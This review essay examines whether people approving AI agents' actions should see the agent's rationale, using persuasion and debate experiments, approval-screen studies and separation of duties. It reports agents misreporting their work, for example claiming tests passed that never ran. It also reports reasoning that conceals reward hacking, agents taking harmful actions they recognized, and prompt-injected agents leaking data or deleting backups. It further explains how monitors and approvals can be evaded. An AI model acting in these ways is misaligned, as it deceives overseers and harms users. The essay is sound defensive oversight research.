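A larger experiment gives firmer support. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate.

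Consultants persuaded judges a great deal, even though the overall change under consultancy was small. Rahman and colleagues split their results by whether the consultant was right, so the acceptance rate for each case can be calculated. Before the sessions, judges agreed with the consultant's position in 62% of cases where it was right and 39% where it was wrong. Afterwards, they agreed in 84% and 63%. Agreement rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and 24 when it was wrong, so the gap between the two rates was almost unchanged. In about half of the 140 sessions where a judge started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer.

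These consultants were ordinary models with no hidden aim. The researchers told them to argue for a position and gave them real reference material to cite. A mistaken agent that sincerely defends its plan could be just as persuasive.

Arguments can mislead model reviewers too. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, consultancy lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, and debate didn't clearly improve it. This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's prose from a case before running its automated check.

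Debate also has a mixed record with human judges. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work found that debate beat consultancy when the models could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having judges answer on their own. An agent that has spent an hour on a server usually has information the approver lacks, so the more favorable result may apply here. But someone would still have to supply the opposing model and give it access to the same server.

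### What the approver knows and the rationale leaves out

An approver is most valuable when they know something the agent doesn't. An engineer, for example, might have heard a colleague complain that the nightly backups were failing. A good approval process would make it easy to act on that knowledge, but reading the agent's reasoning may make approvers rely less on what they know.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI model had the same ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, which they knew the model lacked. This rating mattered more to the outcome than either of the others. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the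 model's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

When participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the model 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

The improvements may have been smaller partly because the reasoning had already helped people a little when they and the model knew the same things. Still, people who read the reasoning agreed with the model more often, even though they knew it was missing the most important fact. Neither deciding first nor shortening the reasoning prevented this. Just trimming the agent's explanation to a few lines may therefore help little.

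People are also bad at noticing what an argument omits. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people read a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether a situation, shown in a picture and text, was morally acceptable. The researchers had introduced one of three kinds of error into many of the arguments. People reported an error in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the arguments that had none, so they probably noticed fewer than 39% of the missing steps.

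A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but barely changed their agreement with the verdict or their reported trust. The exact rates may not carry over, because moral questions have less clear answers than whether a server has a recent backup. But the broken backup job is this kind of error. The agent never checked the date of the latest backup, so its rationale doesn't mention it, and nothing in the rationale is obviously wrong.

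### Why a rationale may not match what produced the action

An agent's rationale may misrepresent why it is proposing the action. A language model generates both the rationale and the tool call as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale describes what caused the tool call.

A rationale that a model writes after choosing an action can be plausible but have little to do with why the model chose it. The one-sided explanations in the exam experiment were an extreme example, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them to defend R1's answers. Participants still rated 83% of them as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's actual reasoning traces.

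Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more likely to be a true account than an explanation written afterward, because it can influence what the model does next. But readers may misjudge that influence. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning about simple arithmetic problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

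Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The arithmetic was easy, so the hard part was knowing how the model used its own text. Levy and colleagues set a demanding test of understanding, and an approver may not need to trace every sentence. But it is risky to assume that the most sensible reason in the text is the one that led to the action.

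Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, rose by 26% in the solutions, while words associated with hacking fell by 61% in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

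An agent can also state a risk accurately and then ignore it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. In three of its set-ups, a DeepSeek agent always received the page with the decisive fact before deciding, yet between 39% and 87% of runs ended in the harmful action. In separate probes, agents recognized the harm, but this didn't reliably determine what they did. An approver shouldn't take an agent's statement that it has considered the risks as evidence that it acted on them.

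Many rationales also describe what the agent has already done, such as checking that newer backups exist. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

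Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed changes to a remote server, but its log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found that the log supported 36. They chose these from claims that simple text matching couldn't settle, so the result isn't an error rate for reports in general.

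When an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. The agent need not have intended to deceive, and the data can't show whether it did. These reports were written at the end of a session, and a summary above an approval prompt may be more or less accurate than they were. But the approver faces the same difficulty, because a check the agent only planned can look the same in its summary as one it carried out.

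### What the rationale can reveal

None of this is a strong reason to keep the rationale from everyone, because models sometimes describe a bad plan in plain words. By Google's figures, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning before training changed its behavior, so a person who read the reasoning then could have found most of them.

The rationale can also reveal a misunderstanding that isn't visible in the command. If the agent writes that it is deleting the backups because they are "the largest temporary files", the engineer can see that it has misread the task. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care both whether the agent is allowed to take an action and whether the action matches what they wanted. The researchers recommend that permission systems keep these two questions separate. The second question is hard to answer without some account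 of the agent's aim.

A model's argument can also help reviewers reject a wrong answer if the argument contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or none at all. The effect depends on people spotting the contradiction, which is easier with two population figures than with a long technical argument.

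*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a study in which 16 people used an agent that divided its work into steps they could inspect and change as it went along. They found errors that a review at the end would have missed. The users could intervene as well as read, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from seeing the agent's decisions. But the result suggests that a rationale is more useful while there is still time to correct the plan than when the agent has finished and asks for approval.

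The evidence is mixed on whether rationales help most when the reader knows the subject. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the model's answers correctly with no explanation and 79.2% with a summary of its reasoning. But the summary reduced the share of their accepted answers that were wrong from 29.2% to 21.4%. They judged only 63.6% correctly with the full trace and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Few participants knew any given answer, so all these figures are uncertain.

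People who had no idea how to solve a problem gained more from the rationale, judging 46.7% of answers correctly without any explanation and 58.9% with the rationale. A knowledgeable reader may still get something else from a rationale, such as a lead to investigate, which a correct-or-incorrect judgment doesn't measure.

People still accept many wrong answers when the rationale is hidden. Without any explanation, they accepted 54% of the wrong exam answers, 60% of the wrong car advice and 78% of the wrong answers to factual questions. An approver who sees only the command may trust the agent simply because it is usually right.

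Asking for arguments on both sides is a possible compromise. An approval prompt could include the best reason not to run the command, such as "no backup newer than four months was found". But it matters where the objections come from, because an agent following planted instructions could list a few trivial ones and leave out the serious one. In the exam experiment, one model gave the answer and a different model argued against it.

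### From judging answers to approving actions

Participants in these experiments on explanations, consultancy and debate judged exam answers, car prices, job candidates and factual or moral claims, not whether an agent's action should run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* studied real decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, but it compared ways of presenting the facts about an action and did not test the effect of the model's arguments for it.

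People approving an agent's actions will probably also accept more after reading its arguments, because this tendency appeared across very different tasks, but the size of the effect may differ. In most of these experiments, a quarter or a half of the model's answers were wrong, whereas an approver may see hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one. An approver who expects few errors has less reason to look for them. Approvers may also have only seconds to decide, while a session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes.

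Consultancy experiments overstate the danger in one respect. Researchers chose the consultant's side at random, so its support for an answer was no evidence that the answer was right. An agent normally proposes harmless actions, so trusting its argument is often reasonable. The experiments are more relevant when an intruder has hijacked the agent with planted instructions, or when the agent has an aim of its own, because it may then defend an action regardless of its merits.

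Approving an action involves judging whether the user wanted it as well as whether a claim is true, so the model's rationale could be more useful here than in an exam.

Finally, an approver can often check the facts. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, but an engineer can look up the date of the last successful backup. Kim and colleagues tested a simple form of checking by attaching links to outside sources. With links and no explanation, agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and agreement with wrong ones fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though people clicked a link only about 28% of the time. When the links came with the model's explanation, agreement with wrong answers rose back to 76.9%.

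## What should an approver see instead of the model's rationale?

An approver who never reads the rationale can't be persuaded by it, but the command alone may tell them too little. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete the files left by an earlier build and rebuild the program. What it deletes depends on a separate instruction file in the project, so an approver who reads only the command can't tell whether it will delete a folder of temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

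Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a model as the approver. They wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the model approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
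| Command and full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command, full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The observed effects came from a trial run. Software saved a copy of the workspace, ran the command with the network switched off, and gave the approver a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the approver blocked the command, the software restored the saved copy.

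Reading the dialogue made the approver more suspicious of dangerous and harmless commands alike. It could tell them apart only when it saw what the command had done. When it could see those effects, adding the dialogue seems to have made results slightly worse, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. But these tasks favored an approver that ignored the dialogue, because deleting the protected file was always wrong. In real work, the user may have asked for that deletion.

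A trial run of the backup deletion would show that the folder ends up empty, so the engineer would see the problem even without knowing that the nightly job had failed. A trial run can't show what happens after an email or a payment goes out. These can't be taken back, so the software running the trial has to block them at the network and report only the attempt. A malicious tool might also detect the trial and behave well until the real run.

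### When a permitted step completes a forbidden task

An approver may know exactly what an action will do but not whether the user has forbidden it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

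Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The approver can see the problem only by connecting the attachment to an earlier step and to the user's original restriction.

The paper proposes a screen with four kinds of information that could take the place of a rationale:

- the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient
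- the requester's original instructions, word for word
- a record of the earlier steps, kept by software that the agent can't alter
- a statement of what the action and the earlier steps add up to

For the invoices, the statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation. The approver compares the statement with "summary totals only", which appears on the same screen. The approver can also open the recorded steps behind the statement.

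### The four-interface experiment

The researchers tested this screen with 80 volunteers, split into four groups of 20 that each used a different interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful. The second-to-last column shows how much more often people approved harmless requests than harmful ones.

| Interface | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Gap (points) | Median time |
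|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | The exact action, the user's instructions and all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | The same facts as the log, organized around a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 | 33.2 s |

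These interfaces reduced acceptance, mainly of harmful requests, whereas the one-sided explanations in the previous section mostly increased it. People also understood the situation better, answering 82% of comprehension questions correctly with the combined-effect screen, compared with 57% with the conventional prompt.

The overall drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper gives no margin of error for it. The contribution of each step is less certain. Going from the log to the combined-effect screen lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The differences between these two screens in comprehension and in harmless approvals could also be due to chance. The saving of about five seconds is somewhat more certain, because its range just excludes zero.

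There is good evidence for giving reviewers the facts, but only weak evidence that adding a statement of the combined effect improves their decisions further. The statement didn't help in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests of this kind with the statement and 7 of 30 without it. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such cases and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

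None of the four groups read a model's arguments, because even the conventional prompt was only a short description. The experiment therefore compares little information with more.

The combined-effect screen gives people more to read, and they rated its workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt. Suppose people made errors at the same rates when only one proposal in a thousand was harmful. For every thousand proposals, switching from the conventional prompt to the combined-effect screen would prevent about 0.3 harmful approvals, cause 58 more needless refusals and add almost five hours of reading. If each needless refusal wastes two minutes, preventing one harmful action would take roughly 22 hours of work. The error rates would probably be different in practice, though, because people who rarely see a harmful proposal have less reason to look for one.

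### Who keeps the record?

A record of earlier steps written by the agent would be another form of rationale, and it could be false in the same way as the reports that claimed tests had passed when nobody had run them. The proposed design therefore uses separate software to record each tool call and its effects, and to track where every file came from. When the agent writes a file after reading three others, the new file's record includes the history of all three.

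This rule avoids losing track of sensitive data, but it is deliberately crude. A file containing only totals would also be derived from the raw invoice rows, so the approver may still have to open the recorded steps to see whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

The volunteers saw correct statements, but in use, software would have to find the violation first. When the researchers tested their software separately on 120 harmful requests, it recognized 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it recognized 69 of 80 with the full record but only 51 when parts were missing. An approver could trust the summary too much in those cases, and the researchers call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries. Their design does at least report missing evidence instead of treating the action as safe.

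Records of long tasks are hard to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed, and kept links to the original entries. They tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions, most of which included a decision that the developer later objected to. With the reorganized records, seven of the models got better at identifying the decisions that needed a person's attention, usually by a modest amount. No one has shown that human approvers benefit as much, but they have even more reason to want a shorter record.

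### What Anthropic hides from its automated check

Anthropic has gone furthest in withholding the rationale, though it withholds it from a model that checks Claude Code's actions rather than from a human approver. The model receives the user's messages and the tool calls, without the agent's descriptions of those calls. Removing the agent's prose prevents the agent from arguing its case, and removing the tools' results keeps out instructions that an outsider may have planted in a file or web page.

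Anthropic compared this with two alternatives. When the check was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the check less likely to be swayed by the agent's framing. When the check was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions of the three versions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages were therefore worth keeping, much as in the invoice example.

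This choice has a drawback. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the check can't determine whether the agent found that ID by looking up the user's jobs or made it up, because lookup results are hidden from the check.

Anthropic has since filled part of the gap by giving the check selected facts that don't require the agent to explain itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the check now receives the current state of the code repository. Before the agent uploads code, the check receives information on whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic reports that attacks designed by an outside firm got past the check less often after these and related changes.

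It's unclear how much of this applies to people. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and because it added the prose and the tool results together, either may have caused the harm. People tire and skim, so a shorter screen might help them more than it helps a model. But they can also doubt a claim because of something they learned outside the transcript, which a model reading a transcript can't do, so withholding the claim might help them less.

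Another experiment suggests that the rationale matters less once the approver has reliable facts. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), models acted as approvers. They caught far more attacks when shown a card that trusted software had generated from the action than when shown the agent's own description. The card also included the agent's explanation, labelled as untrusted, and removing it made hardly any difference.

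An approver who gets the facts and the model's rationale together may not look at the facts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind the verdict, and most named these as their most useful source. But they used the documents less when the system also gave an explanation, and those who trusted the system more tended to rely more on its explanations. These results are a reason to at least show approvers the facts before the rationale.

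### Approving one exact action

A good approval screen is useless if the agent can do something else after the person approves. Kodathala and colleagues point to European payment rules that deal with this problem. Under these rules, the code that confirms a remote payment is void if the amount or payee changes from what the payer was shown.

The same principle can work for agents. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a separate gateway stores the proposed action and calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action does. The gateway generates the approval card from the stored action, and the approver's phone signs the digest. The gateway then runs the stored action. If the agent sends a different version, the digests don't match and the gateway rejects it.

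Their email example shows why the card and the action must match. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss, and a compromised agent blind-copies an attacker. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but a card generated from the action lists both recipients. A signature for an email to the boss alone can't authorize one that also goes to the attacker.

The approval should also expire after one use, because otherwise an agent with permission to make one payment could make it twice. *Agenra* (2026) describes a single-use permit that covers one operation with one set of arguments. The permit is used up even if the tool fails, so trying again requires a new approval.

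Matching the text of a command isn't always enough, because the same text can have different effects. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that an approved command to save code changes often also saved an edit that nobody had approved, because a script in the project ran automatically alongside it. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes the same weakness in approved files and lists designs in which the approval also covers whatever the file depends on.

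For the backups, the engineer could approve a list of named files instead of a rule about files older than 90 days. If another backup passed the 90-day mark before the command ran, it would be safe because it wasn't on the list. The approval could also require that a newer backup still exists.

Under strict matching, every harmless change triggers another prompt for someone who may already be tired of them. Kodathala and colleagues let an approver allow similar later actions with a different message or an amount up to a fixed limit, but never with a different recipient, account or file. That restriction seems sensible, because a change of recipient can turn a routine action into a theft.

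### Judging before reading the rationale

Withholding the rationale completely would also hide useful admissions, such as the agent writing that the backups are "the largest temporary files". One compromise is to show the rationale only after the approver has studied the facts and recorded a judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants, who would write down their conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the software reveals the model's answer. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make people cling to their own mistakes.

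Recent tests of having people judge before they see advice have had weak results. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, they answered first and saw the advice only if it disagreed with them. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer about 84% of the time, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start.

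In another of these experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the advice. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and tended to follow it when they saw it. They did better without the advice when the AI system was wrong and worse when the system was right, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

Doctors didn't clearly benefit from making their own diagnosis first, either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's opinion before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw it before scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

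But these experiments mostly measured how well people use good advice. The AI system in the medical trial did at least as well alone as the clinicians did with its help, so it is not surprising that hearing from it early was no disadvantage. An approver's job is to catch the rare proposal that is wrong, so how often people stick to a correct refusal matters more than their average score. On that measure, the 84% in the face-matching experiment is fairly encouraging.

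In the medical trial, the researchers told the AI system to analyze each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer, which the system could already see, influenced its analysis. An agent that knows why an approver is inclined to refuse could likewise tailor its argument to those reasons. The agent should therefore write its rationale before the approver records a judgment, and the software should store that judgment where the agent can't read it.

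The quality of the first judgment probably matters too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who spent longer on their own decision were less likely to let an AI system change it, while people with no prior knowledge of AI were easily swayed from a correct choice. The people who took longer may have been more careful to begin with, so forcing everyone to wait might not have the same effect. In the hiring experiment from the previous section, everyone decided first, and reading the model's reasoning still made them agree with the model more.

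Asking the approver a specific question may work better than asking for a verdict. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people think while reviewing an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Among the 214 participants, a prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, although participants found a "what if" prompt more helpful. An engineer who has to write down what must be true for the backup deletion to be safe may well think to check for a newer backup.

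### Showing arguments on both sides

The other compromise is to show the approver the case against the action as well as the case for it. In the exam experiment, people who saw both cases accepted wrong answers least often, though the difference from showing no explanation could easily be chance. Warren and colleagues describe a stricter version, called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option and recommends none.

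Arguments on both sides might alert an approver to a risk they would never have thought of, which recording their own judgment first can't do. But the arguments take time to read, and a weak objection can make a bad action look well examined. Recording a judgment first needs no second model to write objections, but the approver has to know enough to form a judgment. An engineer who has never worked with the backup system would probably gain more from a good objection than from judging first, and the reverse is probably true for one who runs it every day.

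Withholding the rationale completely is the simplest of the three, and it makes most sense when software can show the whole effect of an action, as with a list of files to delete. It is harder to justify when the approver needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

If approvers do read the rationale, an organization could limit the damage by requiring a new fact from a source outside the agent's control before an approver changes a refusal to an approval. An engineer who had refused the deletion and then read in the rationale that newer backups existed would have to see the date of one before approving the deletion. An approver could change an approval to a refusal because of the rationale alone, since the worst result is a needless delay.

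## Does it help to separate the reader from the approver?

Having one person read and another approve should protect fairly well against haste, pressure and dishonesty. It is less certain to protect against a persuasive agent, because the agent may convince the reader, who then convinces the approver. No published experiment appears to have tested the split with people overseeing AI agents, so the closest evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check the same dose.

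### The requester may not approve

In the simplest kind of separation, the person who gave the agent its task can't approve what it proposes. The engineer asks the agent to free disk space, the agent proposes deleting the old backups, and the software sends the proposal to a colleague. The deletion runs only if the colleague agrees.

This takes the decision away from the person who most wants the task finished. The colleague isn't worried about a full disk and hasn't spent an hour watching the agent work. But if the colleague reads the same rationale, whatever would have persuaded the engineer can persuade them too. They may also know less about the backups and assume the engineer has already checked. And the engineer can still pressure them by asking for a quick approval.

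The payments company Stripe offers this kind of separation for agents that move money. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that a business can give an agent its own API key, which identifies the agent's requests. By default, Stripe holds six kinds of these agents' actions for approval, including refunds, payouts and currency conversions. A designated reviewer approves or denies each request, and Stripe completes or discards the action accordingly. Requests expire if nobody approves them within 14 days.

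Stripe says "a user can't approve their own request", but it treats an agent's key as a separate actor from the account's administrator. The owner of a one-person business can therefore tell an agent to make a payout and then approve it. The agent still can't make the payout alone, but only one human is involved. In a larger business, an employee who runs an agent could presumably approve its requests too if they were a designated reviewer, so the business would need to consider this when choosing reviewers.

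GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a stricter rule for its coding agent, Copilot. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes for people to review before adding them to the project. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, the person who asked for the work can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must approve it too. Without this rule, the requester could pass as an independent reviewer, because Copilot is formally the author.

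That second approval may now come from a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that projects can let Copilot code review submit an approval that counts towards the requirement, although this is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot code review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Together, these features might let one Copilot system approve what another wrote, with the requester as the only person involved. An organization that wants a second person has to require one explicitly.

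### The approver sees only a brief

A stronger separation keeps the agent's argument away from the approver altogether. It could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software stores the exact version that would run.
2. The reader studies the rationale, questions the agent and checks its claims against other sources.
3. The reader writes a short brief that lists the relevant facts, the source of each one and anything they couldn't confirm. It contains no recommendation.
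4. The approver sees the brief and the stored action, and decides.

In a good brief about the backups, the reader might write that the command would delete every file in the folder, that the newest file is four months old, that they found no copy elsewhere, and that the engineer had asked only for more space. The approver could then see the problem without knowing anything about `find` commands.

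When the roles are separate, the approver isn't directly exposed to the agent's confidence and fluency, or to instructions an outsider has planted for whoever reads its messages. The reader can spend an hour on a difficult case while the approver reads half a page, which should also reduce approval fatigue. If the reader isn't the requester, neither the reader nor the approver has a personal interest in finishing the task.

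But the approver depends on the reader's choice of facts. A reader who believes newer backups exist may write "newer backups have replaced these files" without checking, or may leave out the backup dates because they no longer seem relevant. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges became much more likely to accept a wrong position after questioning the model that argued for it. A reader persuaded this way could write an honest, neutral-sounding brief that leads the approver to the same mistake.

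A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the share of harmful proposals on which the agent persuades the reader, *a* the approval rate after a brief from a persuaded reader, and *b* the approval rate after a brief from an unpersuaded one. The unsafe approval rate is then

*u = q · a + (1 − q) · b*

With invented values of 60% for *q*, 90% for *a* and 10% for *b*, the approver lets through 58% of harmful proposals. An approver who never made a mistake after a sound brief would still let through 54%. If instead *b* stays at 10% but the approver also sees a few facts generated by software, such as the date of the newest backup, and this lowers *a* to 50%, the rate falls to 34%. In this example, giving the approver facts that don't pass through the reader helps far more than asking the approver to be more careful with the brief.

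### Both people judge separately

The reader and the approver can also decide separately, with the action running only if both approve. The reader works from the rationale and the agent's answers, while the approver works from the exact action, the requester's instructions and facts recorded by software. Each records a decision before seeing the other's. If they disagree, they can compare their reasons and reconsider if one of them finds a new fact.

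This is the only one of these arrangements in which persuading the reader isn't enough to get a harmful action approved. The approver hasn't read the argument or a summary of it, and doesn't know that the reader has said yes. If the approver is hurried and misses the harm, a reader who has done the job properly will still block the action. The reader can also catch problems that are visible only in the rationale, such as a misreading of the task.

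Some harmful actions would still get through. If the monitoring software wrongly reports that last night's backup succeeded, it can mislead both people. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too. The two will probably refuse more harmless actions, since either can stop one, and the approver may refuse because they lack context. How many more errors two people catch than one depends on how often they make the same mistakes (see the next section for the calculation).

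The separation is easy to lose. If the reader messages the approver, "This one's fine, can you sign off?", the approver hears the reader's conclusion before forming their own. Software can help by hiding each person's decision until both have decided, but it can't stop them from talking.

### An approver who acts in bad faith

Some approvers may want a harmful action to run. Control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses this risk. It requires an organization to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, then set people's access to match. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control for systems of moderate and high impact.

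The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that separation "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". A dishonest engineer who tells an agent to delete the backups can no longer approve the deletion alone, but can still get approval from a willing colleague, or from one who approves whatever they are sent.

AI agents also create a way around the rule that people may not approve their own requests. A dishonest employee could plant instructions in the backup folder, wait for a colleague's agent to read them and propose deleting the backups, and then approve the deletion. The records would show that the colleague set the task and the employee approved the action, even though only the employee wanted the backups deleted.

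If the reader writes a brief for the approver, a dishonest reader can leave out the decisive fact, and a dishonest approver can ignore the brief, although the stored copy would later show what the approver knew. If both people must agree instead, neither can get the action through alone, but either can block it. The organization therefore needs a way to replace someone who keeps refusing harmless actions.

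Weakening the approval rule may be easier than deceiving the other person. Stripe lets administrators edit or delete its default rules for agents, but a business can also require approval for rule changes. Someone could also get around a rule that only refunds above $500 need approval by having an agent issue ten refunds of $400. Stripe offers a condition based on the number of requests in a given period, which could catch this. The discussion of AC-5 recommends that the people who manage access controls not also manage the audit records, so that someone who loosens a rule can't hide the change.

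### Second sign-offs after incidents at Amazon

Amazon is the clearest documented case of a company adding a second person after an incident involving an AI agent, although Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. The *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon Web Services system was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire's account of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

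Amazon replied that the incident affected one service in one region, and blamed a person's error in setting up access rights. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. But it also announced new safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. Such a review could have caught a badly configured role before any agent used it, but it doesn't require a second person to approve each action.

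After outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026, *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Senior engineers would reportedly have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

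Other reports describe a broader rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reported that for 90 days engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. That report and Amazon's denial can both be true if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not an AI tool had helped. The Safety Mag describes the rule as a temporary measure to give the company time to strengthen its longer-term safeguards.

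A rule based on which system is being changed is arguably easier to enforce than one based on whether AI was used, because engineers don't have to declare their tools. Neither of Amazon's statements includes figures on whether the extra reviews prevented outages, so the case shows only that a large company thought a second reviewer was worth the delay.

### What nurses' double-checks show

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks. Before a nurse gives certain drugs, a second nurse often has to confirm the drug, the dose and the patient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organization, calls a check independent when both nurses work from the original order without knowing each other's result. Researchers call a check primed when the second nurse hears the answer first, for example when the first nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units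 of insulin, can you check it?"

Hospital staff often don't think it's important for the two people doing a double check to work independently. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites a 2016 study in which a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

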